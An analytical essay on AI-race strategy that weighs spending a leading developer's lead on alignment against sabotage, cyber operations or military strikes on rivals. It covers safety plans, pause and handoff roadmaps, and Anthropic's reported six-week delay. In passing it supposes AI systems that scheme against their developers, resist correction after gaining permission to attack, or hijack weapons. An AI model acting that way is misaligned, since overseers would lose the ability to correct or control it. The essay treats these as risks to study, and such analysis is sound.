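The 12 months in the top row is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan then worked out what share of borrowed progress would be consistent with it. Nobody has measured that share for China. If it is about 80%, the leader has nearly enough time for the middle total, and better security could add the remaining months. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas reach the rival raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

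This is the most hopeful result for a leader that needs 14 months. It no longer holds if the rival steals the finished model, and it offers little help against another American developer, which has plenty of computing power and strong research.

### A chain of acts

Some alignment researchers doubt that any single act has to be decisive. They expect many smaller measures to add up, each slowing dangerous projects a little or making alignment easier. A leader could apply the same reasoning to attacks, using a small early one to delay rivals and gain time for a larger act.

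Let L be the usable lead, Tₙ the month in which the leader completes act n, and Gₙ the delay that act gains. The leader stays ahead only if every act satisfies

Tₙ ≤ L + G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ₋₁.

For a single act, this is the original condition that the required lead must not exceed the usable lead. The example below starts with a usable lead of seven months and uses the middle estimates. In it, the leader carries out four cyber operations that each gain two months, then destroys its rivals' data centres and chip supply, which gains two years.

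| Act | Completed in month | Rivals would catch up in month | Delay gained | New catch-up month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyber operation | 6 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Third | 10 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Fourth | 12 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Strike on data centres and chip supply | 14 | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Newly built weapons ready for enforcement | 38 | 39 | | |

On paper, the chain works and turns a seven-month lead into more than three years. But the leader is never more than a month ahead of failure. It would also have to decide to attack before the lead time began, or the first operation would come too late. And it would carry out the early operations before it had validated its system, so people would have to check all the AI's work.

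If the rivals' defences improved and each cyber operation gained half as much time as the one before, the four together would gain 3.75 months instead of eight. Further operations could never push the catch-up month past 11, and the leader needs it to be 14. Even if each of the five attacks had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeeded would be only 59%.

A rival may also use the delay to gather computing power. In Gan's example, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it restarted after two years. A series of acts that holds back research without stopping the supply of chips therefore leaves less time for each successive act.

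A state could shorten the chain by starting with the military strike. Bombing data centres does not require advanced AI, so on the middle estimates the state needs only five months of groundwork, a month for approval and a month for the attack. Those seven months just fit within the lead, and the two years gained would leave enough time to align a system for a second act. This is the simplest chain and probably the most dangerous, because the state would start a war with a nuclear power before it had any AI that could protect it from retaliation.

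### The case that a short lead is not enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any level of AI is decisive against all lower levels. If AI advances through numbered levels, a developer at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29, which would have nearly the same tools to defend itself. They add that military strength depends largely on having enough of the important weapons, and that slow progress in robotics could delay their production.

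Nobody knows how wide the gap would have to be. If it had to match the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, a leader would need to be 21 months ahead at the recent pace of progress. But the index measures test results rather than military power, so the lead required could be very different.

Getting so far ahead may be difficult too. Each improvement at the frontier tends to take more resources than the last, while a follower can learn from the leader's models. Security at AI companies is also poor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five would withstand the most serious operations by a capable state. They doubt that a company could reach level four in a few months, so a leader that began to improve its security when its lead began would probably finish too late. *Mutually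 Assured Deregulation (2025)* likewise argues that supporters of an AI race mistake a temporary head start for a permanent position.

*The Manhattan Trap* focuses more on what rivals do while the leader is still working. It argues that if AI improves a country's military power gradually, other countries can build their own systems and keep up. If they can see early that one project will end in dominance, they can attack it before it finishes. Tighter secrecy makes it harder for rivals to copy the work through spying, but gives them more reason to use force.

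The leader could escape this dilemma in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. It might hide its progress, which would be hard for so large a project. Or its rivals might hold back because they still hoped to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough for a careful decisive act may therefore also be long enough to provoke an attack.

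This argument is stronger against factories than against software. Aligning a powerful system looks much like ordinary AI development from outside, and the leader could probably hide preparations for a cyber operation for about a year. A rival might not recognise the danger until a few weeks before the attack. But suspicion might also lead it to attack earlier, whether or not the leader was planning anything.

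Both papers also argue that an intelligence explosion could undermine a decisive advantage, because the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, and a country that has lost control of its AI does not have a decisive advantage. A fast takeoff therefore makes a seven-month lead worth more but makes the three-month estimate for alignment and validation harder to believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their arguments are not conclusive, and that AI which keeps finding better training algorithms could create a large gap.

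### What the two sides disagree about

The most important dispute is over whose research speeds up. Amadori and colleagues describe proponents of dominance who expect automated research to widen any gap between developers. The time Chinese developers take to match each new American model should keep growing if those proponents are right, and keep shrinking if Kokotajlo's correction is right and most progress remains shared. The fall in catch-up times so far slightly favours Kokotajlo's view, but the recent figures are biased towards short leads and come from a time when people still did most of the research. The models released in 2027 will be a better test, particularly if OpenAI's recent gains in pretraining turn out to be unique to it.

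Aschenbrenner and his critics also disagree about whether a leader would have to build weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the first superhuman systems to be dangerous enough by themselves, so he would predict that software alone can disable a well-defended country. His critics would predict temporary disruption, followed by a long wait while the leader built weapons. Past cyber operations support the critics, but none of the attackers had AI far more capable than the defenders' AI.

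Finally, Aschenbrenner and *The Manhattan Trap* disagree about how a rival would act once it saw it was losing. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's hope that once an American victory was certain, China would accept a deal that promised it non-interference and a share of the benefits. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts sabotage or war before that point. Aschenbrenner also worries about last-ditch sabotage, so he wants to offer the deal before China becomes desperate. His plan works only if China comes to believe, within a few months, both that it has lost and that the United States will keep its promise.

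## Is a short lead better spent on safety work or on acting against rivals?

A developer seven months ahead of its rivals should probably spend most of that lead on safety work. Preparing an act against rivals uses some of the same people and computing power, so it gains time for safety only if each month of preparation delays the rivals by more than a month. On the middle estimates, a cyber operation takes six months to prepare and delays rivals by only two, so it would not gain time. And if a poorly aligned system carries out the act, the result may be worse than doing nothing.

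Safety work and action against rivals compete most directly inside the AI company. The engineers who could audit a model are often the ones who could adapt it for an attack, and both jobs need time on the company's best processors. Military planning for a strike competes less with safety work, because the officers who do it would not otherwise be working on AI alignment.

### Splitting a seven-month lead

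Suppose the leader's system has a 60% chance of being misaligned on the day the lead begins, and each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. After s months of safety work, the chance is

60% × 0.9ˢ.

Suppose also that each month of preparing an act gains g months of delay, and that the leader spends the whole delay on safety. If it puts x months of a seven-month lead into the act, the total time for safety work is

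(7 − x) + g × x

months, which is more than seven only if g is greater than 1.

| Use of the lead | Delay gained per month of preparation | Total safety work | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months on safety | none | 7 months | 29% |
| 4 months on safety, 3 on an act | a third of a month | 5 months | 35% |
| 4 months on safety, 3 on an act | 2 months | 10 months | 21% |

A third of a month is the rate for the cyber operation. Two months is a hopeful guess about a much more effective act.

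The 21% applies only if people carry out the act themselves or check everything the AI contributes. If the system acts on its own, the leader has to trust it after four months of safety work, when it still has a 39% chance of being misaligned. That is higher than the 29% the leader could have reached without acting. A longer delay afterwards wouldn't help, because a misaligned system that already had permission to attack might not let anyone correct it.

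Real acts are harder to divide up than this, since a half-prepared operation gains nothing. A leader that spent six months on the cyber operation would have three months in total for safety work, leaving a 44% risk. A military strike on data centres and chip factories does much better under the formula. Officials would do most of the planning, so the company could keep its seven months for safety work, add the 24 gained by the strike, and reduce the risk to about 2%. But the formula includes only the risk of misalignment, not the risk of nuclear war.

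### Greenblatt's five plans

The time available for safety work depends on who is willing to support it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out five plans, ordered by how much political will they need.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
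| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None |

He estimates the risk that AI takes control from people at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and lead time cannot explain the whole difference, because the plans also differ in how seriously people try to prevent this outcome.

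A seven-month lead over China falls within Plan C's range. A company whose American rival is one to four months behind is at the bottom of that range or below it, unless the two can agree to slow down together. On the earlier estimates, repeated strikes might gain about three years, which is roughly Plan B. Only inspections that the other powers accept would likely gain the ten years of Plan A.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies have the most influence. Plan C ends in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which people let AI systems take over managing AI development, including aligning their successors.

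### When to pause

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since worked out Plan C in an alignment roadmap, one of the supplements to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They call it a very rough draft and admit an AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. They assume the leading company is one to 12 months ahead and its managers would slow down for several months to reduce the risk. But they expect those managers to accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

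The roadmap has four phases. In the preparation phase, AI is still too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research. The next phase begins when AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. From then on, the company uses its systems for safety work while guarding against the possibility that they are scheming against it.

The third phase is the pause, which by default starts when the systems are capable enough that a handoff would work if they were also aligned. At a minimum, they could then automate both AI research and continuing safety work. During the pause, the company stops increasing their general capabilities and works on making them trustworthy. The fourth phase begins with the handoff.

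Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this "burning the lead." He explains that a company would wait so long to do it because systems on the brink of superintelligence are the best research assistants it will have before it must take the final risk. He adds that several safety-minded companies could pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts.

The roadmap gives one estimate of how much the company gains by waiting. It assumes that if AI speeds up AI research n times, it speeds up safety research n^0.6 times, because safety results are harder to check. A five-month pause would then be worth about ten months of ordinary safety work if AI made AI research three times faster, and 25 months if it made it 15 times faster.

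The pause should use most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems need time after the handoff to build safe successors and deal with rivals. Each extra month of pause makes the handoff safer but also makes a rival more likely to overtake the company. With a seven-month lead, the company might pause for five months and keep two in reserve.

A company with an unusually large lead could also pause earlier. So could a company whose rivals depend mostly on stealing its models and methods, because those rivals would slow down when it paused. In that situation, American companies might do best to advance only as fast as China would on its own.

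*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* gives several reasons to doubt that a late pause would happen. The profits from continuing would be enormous. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and it will probably be better at capabilities research because progress there is easier to measure. And if one person in a garage can do work that used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors will find it harder to catch secret projects.

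The difficulty with inspectors matters more for an international pause than for a company deciding how to use its own lead, but the temptation to continue applies to both. A chief executive who has promised to stop at a certain level will reach it just when stopping costs the most money, with a rival a few months behind.

### Bostrom's case for a brief pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar timetable from a different starting point. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

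His calculation counts only the interests of people alive now. He supposes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence at once or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

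Delaying the launch gives researchers time to make it safer, although some people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and slow progress is not worth waiting for. Under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

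A "brief" wait can still be longer than the leader's lead. If the risk starts at 60% and falls by a tenth each month, as in the seven-month example, Bostrom's reasoning implies waiting about 33 months, until the risk is down to 2%. Even someone who gives full weight to the daily deaths would therefore want almost five times the present lead over China. Anyone who also counts future generations would usually want to wait longer still.

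### After the handoff

Once the company has handed over to AI systems it trusts, it still has rivals who may build a dangerous one. The roadmap sketches four end states in which nobody does:

1. Share: the leader finds an alignment method cheap enough for its rivals to adopt.
2. Outrace: the leader's AI stays ahead of every rival, first in software and then in physical technology.
3. Regulate: governments bar the rivals from building such systems, or make everyone use safe methods even if they are expensive.
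4. Sabotage: the leader stops the rivals' projects, for example by hacking them.

Regulation and sabotage can both stop competitors. Sabotage extensive enough to do this would be a decisive act, while regulation would work only on companies a government can control or on countries that agree to it.

Which of these is possible depends largely on how much extra time and resources alignment takes. If safe methods continue to take much more than unsafe ones, rivals in a hurry won't use them voluntarily. The leader will also find it harder to outrace them while spending time and resources on safety that they don't.

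In this plan, the company spends most of its lead on alignment before acting against rivals, and trusted AI systems would manage the act. This order avoids the worst case in the seven-month example, where a leader attacks with a system it has hardly checked. But on the middle estimates, the two-month reserve would cover only final approval and execution, not the six months of preparation for a cyber operation. Unless the AI systems could prepare several times faster, the company would have to start during the pause, which is meant for safety work.

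The roadmap sets aside some AI labour for buying time before the handoff. The AI systems could design better ways to verify an agreement, give demonstrations that persuade governments to take the danger seriously, or do weapons research. Work on verification seems safer than work on weapons, since the roadmap warns that misaligned systems might hijack any weapons they helped to develop.

### Lengthening the lead by sabotage or agreement

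Governments could also try to lengthen the lead before the company has to use it. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would try this by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown.

Plan B is their fallback if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens. The United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. One difference from Plan C is that the United States would be willing to sabotage Chinese projects.

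Lifland prefers an agreement because he thinks getting the risk very low requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the research. If he is right, sabotage that gains a few months cannot replace an agreement, although it might help keep the leader ahead until one is possible. Preparing sabotage could also undermine the talks, because if China discovered the preparations, it would have good reason to think the offer of a deal was a trick.

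*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, rather than forecasts, a negotiated slowdown called Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The leader gives its lead away instead of using it. Published research lets dozens of companies around the world catch up, and each side can destroy the other's newer computing hardware if the deal breaks down.

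A leader that accepted such terms would give up the option of a decisive act in return for perhaps ten years of safety work. No act in the seven-month example gains nearly as much time. But the other side also has to agree, and if it refuses, the leader may have used up its lead by then.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

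### Sharing methods or stepping aside

A leader can also reduce the danger from rivals by helping them become safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's version of this a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods for others to adopt and tries to make responsible practices an advantage in recruiting. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

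Sharing safety methods with rivals uses up little of the lead, provided that the methods don't also help them build more capable models. It can make each month of safety work more valuable, because the same result reduces the risk from several projects at once. An act against rivals only postpones the risk from their projects.

Amodei accepts that this influence is strongest for the company in front, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

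A more drastic option in the roadmap, which it calls "self immolation", is for the company to stop advancing, let its rivals overtake it and put everything into safety research, which it then gives to whoever finishes. This would also give governments strong evidence that the company believed its own warnings. The main objection is that the rival might not apply the research properly, although the roadmap warns that a company could easily make this argument out of self-interest. Chief executives would probably refuse to step aside anyway.

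In a comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader explains why a company might refuse in good faith to stop alone. Suppose it puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% if it wins the race and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make sense only if the research it gave away raised the chance of a good outcome under another winner from 60% to more than 80%. But the leaders of every company may believe that theirs is the careful one, and they can't all be right.

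Alexander similarly objects that people who want safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness have no plan for what happens if the race continues. He would work for a global pause first, but wants companies to stay able to carry out Plan C if that effort fails. His objection is strongest against a company that simply closes, because one that kept doing safety research and handed over the results would at least have a plan, though a risky one.

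### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, a leading developer, recently delayed its next model to spend time on safety. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

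Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

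Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

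A six-week delay to one training run delays AI reaching a dangerous level by only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the run waits. They can test new methods and improve existing models, and the run will benefit from their discoveries when it starts. The company loses only the extra progress that the new model would have contributed during those weeks.

A simple formula shows the effect. If the new model would make research r times as fast, going without it for T days sets progress back by

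T × (1 − 1/r)

days. With a delay of 42 days and a model that speeds up research by 6%, the setback is 2.4 days. This is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, whose estimate Lifland and his colleagues think is slightly too low.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and keeps the best available AI from helping to build its successor. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still finds the wait hopelessly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model.

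The small estimate is disappointing for anyone who hoped the delay would slow AI down, but encouraging for a company trying to preserve its lead. Anthropic gets six more weeks to work on alignment and security and loses only a few days of progress. Some readers suspect the loss is even smaller, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and needed the time for later stages of their training.

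Delays will set the company back further as AI does more of the research. If the next model doubled the speed of research, the same six-week delay would set the company back three weeks. If the company also stopped all other work on capabilities, as Plan C requires during its pause, it would lose all six weeks.
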